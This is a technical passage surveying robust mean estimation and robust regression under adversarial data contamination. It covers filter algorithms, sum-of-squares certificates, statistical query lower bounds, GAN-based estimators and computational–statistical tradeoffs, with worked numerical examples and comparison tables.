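The guarantee no longer holds at ε = 1/3, as an example with three points shows. Suppose the clean points are 0 and 1, the attacker adds a point at 1,001, and the defender may discard one point. If the defender discards 0, the remaining points have a mean of 501, which is 500 away from each of them and 501 away from 0. Giving 0 some weight back would therefore raise the variance, so the search is stuck at a variance of 250,000, although discarding 1,001 would give 0.25.

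With less corruption, the attacker can't create a bad stationary point of this kind far from the truth. Suppose 80% of the data are at 0, 10% are clean points at −1, and the attacker puts the last 10% at some positive position. Discarding the clean points at −1 is stationary only if the outliers are at 1.29 or less. At 1.29, the variance of the remaining data is 1.65 times what it would be if the defender discarded the outliers instead, which is exactly the factor in the theorem.

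The filter avoids the three-point trap because it starts with equal weights. The starting mean is 334, so the point at 1,001 has by far the largest score and loses all its weight. Each of the two clean points keeps about three quarters of its weight, and the new mean is 0.5.

The table compares the guarantees. The first two columns of numbers give the covariance norm in units of σ², and the last two give the largest possible distance between the reported mean and the clean points' mean, in units of σ.

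| Solution | Covariance norm, ε = 0.1 | Covariance norm, ε = 0.3 | Error, ε = 0.1 | Error, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| Any stationary point | 1.65 | 49 | 0.81 | 6.93 |
| Filter | 2.81 | 8.75 | 0.91 | 2.80 |

Stationary points have the better guarantee up to about 21% corruption, and the filter does above that. Neither guarantee is close to that of the exact minimum when nearly half the data are bad. At 45% corruption, the filter's error bound is about 11.6σ, compared with 4.2σ for the exact minimum. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can match the best rate, up to a constant, all the way to 50% corruption.

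### The convex problem underneath

Oliveira and colleagues explain the benign landscape by tracing all the difficulty to the defender not knowing the true mean. If the defender knew it, they could measure deviations from it, and the variance in each direction would be a weighted average of fixed numbers. The largest of these variances would then be a convex function of the weights. Without the true mean, the defender has to measure deviations from the weighted mean, which changes with the weights.

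Diakonikolas and colleagues had already used this hidden convexity in 2016, in a second algorithm presented alongside the filter. They considered the weightings whose spread around the true mean is close to that of a clean Gaussian. These form a convex set, but the defender can't write it down. Standard convex optimisation methods can still work with a procedure that takes any weighting outside the set and returns a flat cut separating it from the set. The top eigenvector gives an approximate version of this cut. This algorithm is slower than the filter but needs slightly fewer samples.

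In their November 2026 paper, Oliveira and colleagues proved that the scores a defender can compute are close enough to the slopes of the hidden convex problem for ordinary descent methods to solve it. The proof requires that the weights remove less than a third of the data. Zhu and colleagues had expected that starting from equal weights would raise this limit to one half for descent methods that enforce the cap on the weights, as it does for the filter. But when Oliveira and colleagues ran experiments with four such methods starting from equal weights, the threshold was still one third.

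### Generalized quasi-gradients

The stationary-point argument uses only one fact about the weights: their average score is no larger than the clean points' average score. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let F(q) be the quantity to minimise, here the covariance norm. A function g that gives each point a score, depending on the current weights q, is a generalized quasi-gradient if, for all allowed weightings q and p,

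average of g under q ≤ average of g under p  implies  F(q) ≤ C × F(p),

for some constant C. For means, g is the filter's score and C is (1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)². Ordinary quasi-gradients have C = 1, which is possible only for functions with a single valley in a certain sense (quasi-convex functions). Allowing a larger C lets the definition cover the covariance norm, and other choices of g cover regression.

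The definition is useful because a defender can aim for the clean weighting without knowing it. If the covariance norm under the current weights is more than C times that under the clean weighting, the average score is also higher under the current weights. Shifting weight from high scores to low ones therefore makes progress toward the clean weighting.

Low-regret algorithms from online learning do this reliably. In each round, the algorithm picks weights, receives the scores and incurs a loss equal to the average score under its weights. Over many rounds, its average loss is hardly more than that of any fixed weighting on the same scores. The clean weighting is one such fixed weighting, so in at least one round the algorithm's average score is almost as low as the clean weighting's, and the weights from that round are nearly as good as the definition guarantees. The defender can recognise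 a good round by computing the covariance norm.

One such algorithm lowers each weight in proportion to its score, as the filter does, but takes smaller steps and then enforces the cap of 1/((1 − ε)n). Extreme outliers would require tiny steps, so the defender prunes them first. The filter needs no pruning because it scales its steps by the largest score.

Enforcing the cap matters when the defender knows that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. With 1% corruption, the filter's threshold is 2.06, so it can miss a cluster that moves the mean by 0.10. The capped algorithm can reduce the covariance norm to about 1.04 in the limit of small steps, so a single cluster can move the mean by only 0.02. The factor for stationary points approaches 1 as ε shrinks, while the filter's approaches 2. The capped algorithm can therefore reach the ε^(3/4) rate for bounded fourth moments and the ε√(log(1/ε))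 rate for sub-Gaussian data. Other versions of the filter also reach these rates by scoring only the most extreme points along v.

### Running time

A dataset of n points in d dimensions contains nd numbers, so reading it takes time proportional to nd. One round of the filter takes little more, because the power method finds a direction of nearly maximum variance in time of order nd log d. Oliveira and colleagues show that using a direction with 90% of the maximum variance lowers the corruption limit for their methods only from 33.3% to 32.1%.

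The bottleneck is the number of rounds, which can reach 2,001 with 20,000 points, 1,000 dimensions and 5% corruption. For larger datasets, the University of Washington notes on filtering recommend first discarding points further than about √(d/ε) from the centre. This limits how large the scores can be, so every round removes a reasonable amount of weight. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to d, and the total time is of order nd², up to logarithmic factors.

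An attacker can force the filter to use about d rounds by placing outliers in many directions. The University of Washington's *Fast algorithms for robust mean estimation via MMW* (2025) gives an example with a pair of outlier clusters on each coordinate axis, one on either side of the centre. The pair on the k-th axis is k times as far out as the pair on the first. The top eigenvector points along the axis with the farthest pair, so each round removes only the farthest remaining pair.

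In this example, a defender could find all the outliers in one round by looking at their lengths. Lengths are useless against the single cluster of the running example, though, where only the direction gives the outliers away. Faster algorithms use a score that covers both cases:

τᵢ = (Xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (Xᵢ − μ),  U = exp(αΣ)/trace(exp(αΣ)).

The score adds up a point's squared deviations along all the principal directions of the data, with weights that sum to 1. A direction with variance s gets a weight proportional to e^(αs). If α is 0, all directions count equally and the score depends only on the length of the deviation. If α is very large, the top eigenvector gets all the weight, as in the ordinary filter. For values of α in between, the score covers every direction with a large variance. For example, if three directions have variances 10, 10 and 1 and α is 1, the first two each get about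 half the weight and the third gets 0.006%.

The matrix multiplicative weights method replaces Σ in this formula with the sum of the covariance matrices from all rounds so far. A direction that has had large variance in many rounds therefore keeps its weight. By the argument in the University of Washington notes, the method halves the covariance norm in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. In the running example, reducing the norm from 901 to below 2.81 takes nine halvings. The algorithm needs only the scores, which it can approximate by multiplying a few vectors by U, so it avoids computing the full d × d matrix, which would be too slow. The total time is of order nd, up to logarithmic factors.

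In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge were the first to reach nearly linear time, by solving a sequence of convex programs. Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li introduced the version with matrix multiplicative weights in 2019. According to Oliveira and colleagues, this version is still the fastest method for data with bounded variance, but it doesn't reach the best accuracy when the clean data has thinner tails.

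The descent methods of Oliveira and colleagues do reach that accuracy if the covariance is known or is the same in every direction, and the defender doesn't need to know how thin the tails are. However, they need more rounds. After T rounds, the error from stopping early is of order T^(−1/4) for the simpler methods, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. A variant that measures each step by how far it moves the weighted mean needs only four times as many, but it must solve a quadratic optimisation problem over all n weights in every round.

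When most coordinates of the mean are zero, a defender can estimate it with less data, but finding the non-zero coordinates takes extra time. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) gives an algorithm for means with at most k non-zero coordinates and corruption up to 1%. Its running time grows as d² times a power of k, and its error is of order k^(1/(2L))√ε, where the defender chooses L. For k = 100, raising L from 2 to 5 lowers the extra factor in the error from 3.2 to 1.6 but increases the power of k in the running time. A second version has a running time that grows more slowly than d² as d increases.

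## What does a more accurate projection cost in computing time and data?

The covariance filter's error is of order √ε, the best possible rate if the defender assumes only bounded variance. Thinner tails allow a smaller error, but the filter can't achieve it because it checks only whether the variance is too large.

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 0.5 in every direction, and the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can cluster it at distance 7.1 from the true mean. This raises the variance along that line to 1, which the defender has to accept, and moves the mean by 0.07. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this obstacle is computational. A trimmed mean in every direction would give a smaller error, but there are too many directions to check.

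A defender who knows the clean covariance can overcome the obstacle by reacting to a much smaller excess of variance. Without that knowledge, the defender can check higher moments. In the example, the cluster raises the fourth moment along its line from 0.75 to about 26.

### When the defender knows the covariance

Suppose the clean data is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. If the covariance is known but different, the defender can rescale the data first. The earlier calculation for a single cluster showed that an attacker who moves the mean by Δ adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. To keep the shift below 0.02 at 1% corruption, the filter has to react to excess variance of only 0.04.

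The University of Washington's *Lecture 6* (2025) proves this for any arrangement of outliers. Let ‖Σ − I‖ be the largest amount by which the weighted variance in any direction differs from 1. The error of the weighted mean is then at most of order

ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(ε × ‖Σ − I‖),

provided that the clean sample has about d/(ε² log(1/ε)) points.

Lowering the basic filter's threshold isn't enough to use this bound. Suppose 1% of the data sit at distance 5, so the variance along that line is about 1.24. Each outlier has a score of about 24.5, and together they contribute 0.245 to the average score. The clean points have much lower scores, but there are 99 times as many of them, so they contribute about 0.99. The basic filter would therefore remove about four times as much weight from the clean points as from the outliers.

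The University of Washington's *Lecture 7* (2025) fixes this by filtering only the points with the highest scores, up to a fraction 2ε of the total weight. In the example, these are all the outliers and about the most extreme 1% of the clean points. Those clean points have an average score of about 8.5, so they contribute 0.085, a third of what the outliers contribute. If no clean point lies farther out than the cluster, one round removes all the outliers, along with clean weight equal to about 0.35% of the total.

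This filter stops when ‖Σ − I‖ falls below Cε log(1/ε) for a constant C. It runs in polynomial time and reaches an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), provided ε is below some small constant. The notes use an unoptimised value, C = 11. With that value, a single cluster can still move the mean by 0.07 at 1% corruption, compared with 0.10 for the basic filter. At 0.1% corruption the figures are 0.009 and 0.032, so the advantage is clear only when corruption is rare.

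Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a defender who knows the clean data are Gaussian can also learn their covariance from the poisoned data. The covariance of centred data is the mean of the matrices XXᵀ, so the defender can treat each matrix as a data point and estimate their mean robustly. This requires a limit on how much the matrices vary. For Gaussian data, an upper bound on the covariance gives that limit, because the covariance determines the fourth moments. Outliers can raise the sample covariance by any amount but can't lower it much, so twice the sample covariance is a safe first bound. Each round of robust estimation then gives a tighter bound for the next. The final Gaussian is within order ε log(1/ε) of the true one in total variation distance.

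A more accurate projection needs more data. Each matrix has about d² entries, and the method needs on the order of d²/ε² points. With 1,000 dimensions (d) and 5% corruption (ε), that is 400 million points, compared with about 130,000 when the covariance is known.

### Higher moments are hard to check

If the data aren't Gaussian and the covariance is unknown, the defender can require the k-th moment to be small in every direction, for some even k above 2. A cluster at distance L adds about εL^k to this moment. If the moment is limited to C, L can be at most (C/ε)^(1/k), and the cluster moves the mean by at most C^(1/k) × ε^(1−1/k). This rate in ε is the best possible for a bounded k-th moment.

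Checking the condition means finding the largest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ (v · (Xᵢ − μ))^k

over all directions v of length 1. For k = 2 the answer is the top eigenvalue, and the power method finds it because an uphill search can't get stuck at a lower peak. For k = 4 it can. The polynomial c₁v₁⁴ + … + c_dv_d⁴ with positive coefficients has a separate peak at each end of every coordinate axis, with heights c₁ to c_d. In this simple case one can read the highest peak off the coefficients, but a general polynomial of degree 4 mixes all the coordinates. The University of Washington's *Lecture 12* (2025) notes that the problem is hard in the worst case for every k above 2.

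### Certificates that a computer can find

A sum-of-squares proof bounds a polynomial in all directions at once, without searching through them. Suppose the data have two independent coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment in direction v is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴. To show that it is at most 2 whenever v has length 1, subtract it from 2(v₁² + v₂²)²:

2(v₁² + v₂²)² − (v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴) = (v₁² − v₂²)².

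A square is never negative, so the bound holds in every direction.

In general, a distribution has certifiably bounded k-th moments, with bound C, if the polynomial

C|v|^k − E[(v · (X − μ))^k]

is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. Each such sum corresponds to a matrix without negative eigenvalues that has one row for every product of k/2 coordinates of v. These matrices form a convex set, so a computer can search them by semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation. The search can miss a true bound, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

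In 1,000 dimensions, the covariance matrix takes up 8 megabytes. A certificate for the fourth moment needs a matrix with about 500,000 rows, which takes up 2 terabytes. A certificate for the sixth moment needs a matrix with about 167 million rows.

### Replacing the eigenvalue test

The filter needs a way to score the points as well as a bound. When the variance is too large, the defender can use the top eigenvector to score them. The sum-of-squares version replaces the eigenvector with a pseudo-expectation, a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most k in the direction v, as if it were averaging over directions. The rule must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, treat the length of v as 1, and never assign a negative number to a square. Every actual average over directions satisfies these conditions, but so do some rules that are not averages.

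By convex duality, the smallest certifiable bound on the data's k-th moment equals the largest value that any pseudo-expectation gives that moment. If this value is small, the mean is accurate to order ε^(1−1/k). If it is large, the defender takes the pseudo-expectation that attains it and scores each point Xᵢ by the pseudo-expectation of (v · (Xᵢ − μ))^k.

The average score over all the data is then large, but the average over the clean points is not, because their certificate bounds the value that any pseudo-expectation can assign to their moment. The outliers must therefore account for most of the total, so the filter removes more weight from them than from the clean points. Without this certificate, a pseudo-expectation could give clean points high scores even if their true moments were small in every direction.

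Lecture 12 also describes a version without a filter, which is closer to the original projection. This version expresses the search for a fraction 1 − ε of the points, their mean, and a certificate for their k-th moment as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Solving the system exactly would mean trying subsets, so the algorithm instead finds a pseudo-expectation over solutions and reports its value for the mean. The proof that an exact solution has an accurate mean uses only inequalities that have sum-of-squares proofs, so the same error bound holds for the reported value.

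### How far up the moments is it worth going?

An algorithm that uses moments of order m needs a number of points n polynomial in d^m and 1/ε, and its running time is (nd) raised to a power polynomial in m. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives these bounds and evidence that the growth is unavoidable. For sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithm suggest that any efficient method with error of order ε^(1−1/t) needs d^(ct) points, for some constant c.

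Each increase in m improves accuracy by less than the one before. At 1% corruption, ε^(1−1/m) falls from 0.10 for m = 2 to 0.032 for m = 4, 0.022 for m = 6 and 0.018 for m = 8. These figures overstate the benefit of higher moments, because the m-th moment of sub-Gaussian data grows with m and multiplies the error by about √m. With that factor included, the values are 0.14, 0.063, 0.053 and 0.050. Most of the improvement comes from using the fourth moment, and there is little reason to go beyond the sixth unless corruption is far below 1%.

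### Which distributions have certificates?

The certificate is trivial for the standard Gaussian because its k-th moment is the same in every direction. Before 2024, researchers also had certificates for data with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, and for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much any smooth function of the data can vary. Many sub-Gaussian distributions are in none of these groups. For a general sub-Gaussian distribution with unknown covariance, polynomial-time algorithms still achieved an error of √ε at best.

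Diakonikolas and colleagues closed this gap by proving that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates for all its even moments, with bounds that match the true ones up to a constant factor inside the m-th power. Many specialists had expected the opposite. The proof compares the distribution with a Gaussian in four steps:

1. By duality, it is enough to show that no pseudo-expectation gives a large value to the m-th moment of a big sample.
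2. This value depends on the m-th powers of the data. Hölder's inequality, which has a sum-of-squares proof, turns it into a power of an expression that is linear in the data.
3. A theorem of Michel Talagrand says that the expected maximum of a family of linear functions is at most a constant times larger for sub-Gaussian data than for Gaussian data.
4. For Gaussian data the maximum is small, because Gaussians have certificates.

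The argument doesn't give an explicit certificate, but the defender's computer can find one as long as one exists.

The 2024 theorem doesn't extend to distributions with only a fixed number of bounded moments if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a conjecture that it is hard to tell whether a large network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. It implies that for any fixed number of moments, some distributions have moments up to that order as small as a Gaussian's, but their fourth moment has no useful certificate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a sub-Gaussian distribution has bounds on moments of every order.

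When the data are assumed only to have a bounded fourth moment, fast algorithms therefore still have error √ε, while unlimited computing time allows ε^(3/4). Diakonikolas and Kane caution that the hardness result concerns certificates, which other kinds of algorithm might not need. For example, the 2024 paper notes that, under certain conjectures, certifying that a Gaussian sample is resilient is harder than robustly estimating its mean.

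### Evidence from statistical queries

Even for Gaussian data with known covariance, the fast filter's error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), while the best possible error is of order ε. The extra factor arises because attackers can remove points as well as add them. Suppose an attacker takes the most extreme 1% of the clean points along some line, which lowers the variance by about 0.08, and moves them all to a distance of 2.9 on one side of the mean, which raises it by the same amount. The variance is still about 1, but the mean has moved by about 0.03.

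Checking the third moment would reveal this attack, but in 1,000 dimensions that means examining about 167 million combinations of three coordinates. A more careful attacker can also make the third moment look normal. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) uses this idea to prove a lower bound on running time.

Their bound applies to statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm has no access to individual data points. It queries the average of a bounded function of the data, receives an answer that may be off by up to τ, and can then choose its next function. An answer of accuracy τ corresponds to about 1/τ² samples, and the number of queries corresponds to running time. The filters fit this description, since variances and scores are averages. Diakonikolas and Kane say that nearly every known statistical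 algorithm with a proven guarantee does too.

The hard cases are distributions that match a standard Gaussian except along one hidden line. Along that line, the data follow a corrupted Gaussian with a shifted mean, and the corruption is chosen so that the first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian. An algorithm therefore can't find the line by asking about those moments. Trying random directions doesn't help either, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the hidden line, and the data look almost perfectly Gaussian along such a direction. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many lines that are nearly at right angles to one another, and each question can rule out only a few of them unless its answer is extremely accurate.

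To reach an error of order ε, a statistical query algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or answers so accurate that simulating them takes about d raised to a multiple of (log(1/ε))^(1/4) samples. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches this error by filtering on higher moments, using time and data of about d raised to a multiple of √(log(1/ε)). The minimum requirement for this class of algorithm lies between these two bounds.

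This gap matters more to theorists than to defenders, because it is a factor of √(log(1/ε)), which is only 2.1 at 1% corruption and 3.7 at one part in a million. The gap disappears if the attacker can only add points. Added points can lower the variance by at most about ε, so they can't cancel the excess variance that the outliers create, and a polynomial-time algorithm then achieves error of order ε.

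The gap between the data needed in principle and the data fast algorithms need is larger when only k of a Gaussian mean's d coordinates are non-zero. About k log d points are then enough in principle for a fixed accuracy, but the statistical query bound indicates that fast algorithms need close to k² points when k is well below √d. With 30 non-zero coordinates out of 10,000, that is roughly 30 times as much data, ignoring logarithms. The gap remains even if the attacker can only add points.

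### A second case: regression with oblivious contamination

*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, October 2025) shows a similar gap against a much weaker attacker. The responses have the form y = x · β + z, where the inputs x are Gaussian and the error z is independent of x. The error is exactly zero with probability at least α and can otherwise follow any distribution. Because the errors can't depend on the inputs, the defender can recover β even if most responses are wrong.

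With unlimited computing time, about d/α points are enough to recover β exactly. The best known fast algorithms need about d/α² points. With 1,000 dimensions and 1% of the responses correct, the fast algorithms need about 10 million points instead of 100,000.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a statistical query algorithm needs either superpolynomially many queries or answers as accurate as those from about √d/α² samples. In their hard case, the errors come from a Gaussian restricted to a grid with spacing of about α. These errors are exactly zero with probability about α, but their low moments are nearly those of an ordinary Gaussian. If the errors were ordinary Gaussian and y depended on x as weakly as it does in this construction, just detecting the dependence would take about √d/α² samples.

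In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 320,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. This shows that some gap exists but leaves most of the distance to 10 million unexplained. If 10% of the responses were correct, the bound would be about 3,200, below the 10,000 points that any method needs, so it would show no gap. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that fast algorithms do need d/α² points. Proving this would take a different hard case, because an efficient algorithm can solve theirs with about √d/α² points.

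None of these bounds rules out a fast algorithm that uses the data in some other way. The classic exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves certain systems of exact equations that no efficient statistical query algorithm can solve. This exception is relevant to noiseless regression, where each correct response is also an exact equation. The bounds also describe the worst case, and a particular dataset may be much easier.

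### Adversarial networks as a heuristic projection

A defender can also attempt the projection directly, without a guarantee on the computation, by training a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing objectives, trained in alternation. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator is trained to find a function whose average differs between the artificial and real data.

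This has the same structure as projecting under the weakened distance. The discriminator searches for the half-space on which a candidate differs most from the data, and the generator searches the well-behaved set for the candidate with the smallest difference. But a half-space has a sharp edge, so moving it slightly usually leaves the number of points inside unchanged, and gradient methods have no direction to follow. *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) replaces the edge with a smooth step such as the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A one-layer discriminator then computes sigmoid(v · x + t), and training adjusts v and t.

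The output of a sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so an outlier can change the average output by at most its share of the data. In the running example with 10% of the data at distance 100, a Gaussian centred on the truth differs from the data by about 0.1 under the best discriminator. A Gaussian centred on the sample mean, 10 units away, differs by almost 0.9. Minimising this difference therefore strongly favours a generator that ignores the cluster.

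To prove a guarantee, Zhu and colleagues treat the smooth step as the cumulative curve of a random variable Z. Comparing two distributions through the smooth step is the same as adding independent noise to both and comparing them with a sharp threshold. The mean-cross lemma then works as before, except for a small extra term that depends on the tails of the noise. For the sigmoid, the total error is at most of order

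ρ(ε̃) + ε̃ log(1/ε̃),  with ε̃ of order ε + √(d/n),

where ρ(ε̃) is the resilience bound for deletions of size ε̃. For sub-Gaussian data this is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Under bounded variance the dependence on ε is optimal, but sampling noise enters as the fourth root of d/n, as it did for the weakened distance without smoothing.

This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which requires finding the best candidate in the whole set and the best discriminator against it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this projection exactly for general sets. They suggest searching a smaller set that a neural network can represent, or adding a penalty for heavy tails. If the smaller set leaves out the clean distribution, the clean distribution's distance from that set loosens the bound, as extra corruption would.

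Training may also stop short of the optimum. A discriminator stuck at a poor solution underestimates the distance, so a bad candidate looks close to the data. The covariance filter avoids this problem because the defender can compute the top eigenvalue and check the answer. For Gaussian data with known covariance, the exact optimum has error of order ε. Gradient training uses the data essentially through averages, so a proof that it always reaches this optimum quickly, however small ε is, would conflict with the statistical query bound.

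### Costs compared

The table lists what each method needs to estimate a mean. It leaves out constants, and the column for points also leaves out logarithmic factors. In the row for unknown Gaussian covariance, the error is that of the whole fitted distribution, in TV.

| Clean data | Method | Order of the error | Points | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | Covariance filter | √ε | d/ε | nd², or nd for the fastest versions |
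| Bounded fourth moment, no certificate | Covariance filter | √ε | d/ε | as above |
| Sub-Gaussian, unknown covariance | Sum of squares, order m | ε^(1−1/m) | polynomial in d^m and 1/ε | (nd)^poly(m) |
| Gaussian, known covariance | Filter on the highest scores | ε√(log(1/ε)) | d/ε² | polynomial |
| Gaussian, unknown covariance | Repeated covariance estimation | ε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | polynomial |
| Gaussian, known covariance | Filter on higher moments | ε | d^O(√(log(1/ε))) | d^O(√(log(1/ε))) |
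| Gaussian, known covariance | Medians in a grid of directions | ε | d/ε² | exponential in d |
| Sub-Gaussian | Adversarial network, exact optimum | ε log(1/ε) | d/ε² | no guarantee |

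## Can the method protect regression and trained models as well as averages?

Projection protects regression as it does averages, provided that any two nearby distributions in the well-behaved set lead to similar fits. Resilience guarantees that nearby distributions in the set have similar averages, and Zhu and colleagues extended the definition of resilience to other targets.

### Resilience for any loss

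Let L(p, θ) measure how badly a parameter θ does on a distribution p, and let θ(p) be the best parameter for p. Zhu and colleagues call p resilient if it meets two conditions, which we can name after their direction:

- **Downward:** θ(p) has loss at most ρ₁ on every distribution r that is left after deleting up to a fraction η of p.
- **Upward:** any parameter with loss at most ρ₁ on some such r has loss at most ρ₂ on p.

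Together they bound the modulus of continuity. If two resilient distributions p and q are within TV distance η, then by the midpoint argument some distribution r is a deletion of both.

1. By the downward condition for p, the parameter θ(p) has loss at most ρ₁ on r.
2. Since r is also a deletion of q, the upward condition for q gives θ(p) a loss of at most ρ₂ on q.

The projection's answer Q and the clean distribution P* are at most 2ε apart, so with η = 2ε the reported parameter has loss at most ρ₂ on P*. This proof does not require the loss to satisfy the triangle inequality. For means, the upward condition follows from the downward one, with ρ₂ = 2ρ₁, which is why the earlier definition of resilience had only one condition.

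The upward condition matters in regression. A parameter may do well on the remaining data only because the deletion removed the points on which it does badly.

### How an attacker can erase a direction

Linear regression predicts a response Y from inputs X by a weighted sum θ · X. The natural loss is the excess loss, which is the average squared error of θ minus the lowest that any choice of θ can achieve.

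Suppose 1% of patients take a drug, so X is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, and the response is exactly θ times X. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can replace every patient who took the drug with one who didn't. The data then contain no information about θ, which could be 5 or minus 5 million. This happens even though the inputs are bounded, and so have very light tails, and the response has no noise. Zhu and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that every estimator has unbounded worst-case error if the inputs are assumed only to be sub-Gaussian. Bakshi and Prasad (2020) proved a similar impossibility for inputs with bounded covariance in *Robust Linear Regression*.

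The missing assumption is that every direction in which the inputs vary must get its variance from many points. Hypercontractivity expresses this by comparing the fourth moment with the squared second moment:

E[(v · X)⁴] ≤ κ⁴ × (E[(v · X)²])² for every direction v.

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, κ⁴ is 3 in every direction, however unequal the variances are. For the drug, κ⁴ is 0.01/0.01² = 100.

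By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the points in any fraction η of the data contribute at most √η × √E[(v · X)⁴] to the second moment. This is at most a fraction κ²√η of the total, so deleting those points leaves at least 1 − κ²√η of it. If the inputs are Gaussian and the attacker deletes 10% of the data, at least 45% of the second moment remains in every direction. In the drug example, deleting 1% gives κ²√η = 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the bound does not rule out losing the whole second moment, which is what happens.

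A defender does not need hypercontractivity if they know a limit on the size of the coefficients and the inputs have light tails and some minimum variance in every direction. The attacker can still hide a direction, but guessing its coefficient wrongly then does limited harm.

### The error bound for regression

Let Z be the residual of the best fit to the clean data, with fourth moment at most σ⁴. At the best fit, the product of the input and Z averages to zero in every direction, because otherwise changing the coefficients would improve the fit. Deleting data can make this average nonzero, which shifts the best coefficients.

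1. Scale a direction v so that v · X has second moment 1. The product (v · X)Z then has variance at most κ²σ², again by Cauchy-Schwarz. By the earlier bound for deletions, its average moves by at most κσ√(η/(1 − η)).
2. How far the coefficients shift depends on how much variance the inputs still have. Hypercontractivity limits that loss of variance, and the downward condition holds with ρ₁ = κ²σ²η/(1 − κ²√η).
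3. On a fixed distribution, the square root of the excess loss behaves like a distance from the best coefficients. If θ and θ(p) both have loss at most ρ₁ on r, replacing one by the other changes predictions on r by at most 4ρ₁ in mean square. Going back from r to p raises this by a factor of at most (1 − η)/(1 − κ²√η).

With η = 2ε, the excess loss is therefore at most

4κ²σ² × η(1 − η)/(1 − κ²√η)².

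For small ε this bound is of order σ²κ²ε. With Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, it is about 3% of the noise variance at 0.1% corruption, 41% at 1% and more than five times the noise variance at 5%. It becomes infinite at 16.7%. Regression is much more fragile than averaging by this measure, though part of the difference comes from loose constants.

For a finite sample, Zhu and colleagues weaken the distance as they did for means. Instead of half-spaces, they compare the probabilities that one set of coefficients beats another by a given margin in squared error. These events have a VC dimension of at most 10d, and the excess loss is then of order

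σ²κ²(ε + √(d/n)).

Under the same assumptions, the best earlier result, by Klivans, Kothari and Meka in 2018, had excess loss of order √ε. At 1% corruption that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the new method. The new method's sampling term, √(d/n), is larger than the excess loss of ordinary least squares on clean data, which is about d/n in units of the noise variance. With 1,000 dimensions and 400,000 points, √(d/n) is 0.05 and d/n is 0.0025.

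The error is smaller if the noise is independent of the inputs. The product (v · X)Z then has a bounded fourth moment, so deletions move its average less, and the excess loss falls to order ε^(3/2). Independence often fails in practice. Price predictions, for example, tend to be further off for large houses than for small ones, so the same few rows can have both extreme inputs and extreme residuals. Bakshi and Prasad proved that the best possible rate is ε^(3/2) with independent noise and ε without it. They also showed that the better rate still holds if large inputs and large residuals don't coincide much more often than they would under independence, as measured by their moments.

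### Computing a robust regression

The hypercontractivity condition involves fourth moments in every direction, so checking it is as hard as the higher-moment problems of the previous section. The search is also less reliable than it is for means. In their paper on quasi-gradients, Zhu and colleagues construct stationary points arbitrarily far from the best solution, however small ε is, so simply moving downhill can fail.

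They avoid these problems with two filters. The first finds the direction v with the largest ratio of fourth moment to squared second moment and lowers the weight of points with large (v · X)⁴. The second scores points by squared residual times (v · X)², which identifies points that strongly influence the fit. Finding v is an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the second filter but requires sum-of-squares certificates for the first. The resulting excess loss is of order ε, but the proof covers only very small corruption levels, below about 0.1% for Gaussian inputs.

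Bakshi and Prasad reach the optimal rates for both kinds of noise with a larger sum-of-squares program. With fourth moments, it needs on the order of d² points, ignoring logarithms, and its running time grows as a high power of the sample size.

Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2025 work on oblivious contamination described regression with adversarial outliers as well understood, both statistically and computationally. But Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), see significant gaps for fast algorithms, even with Gaussian inputs. These gaps arise when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as measured by the condition number K, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

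Suppose the inputs' largest variance is 1 and the current coefficients are off by a distance Δ in the direction with the smallest variance, 1/K. The average gradient that would correct them has length Δ/K. A robust estimate of that gradient can be wrong by about √ε × Δ, so the error can be as large as the gradient itself unless √ε is below 1/K. At 5% corruption, ignoring constants, K must be below about 4.5, so the largest standard deviation can be only about twice the smallest. Measuring errors relative to the inputs' spread relaxes the requirement from εK² < 1 to εK < 1, which allows a ratio of about 4.5 between the standard deviations.

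The table shows excess loss in units of the noise variance, for Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance and independent Gaussian noise. It omits constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of points for 1,000 dimensions and 5% corruption.

| Method | Excess loss | Works when | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent | εK² | εK² is small | d/ε | 20,000 |
| Algorithm of Adil and colleagues | εK | εK is small | d/ε⁴ | 160 million |
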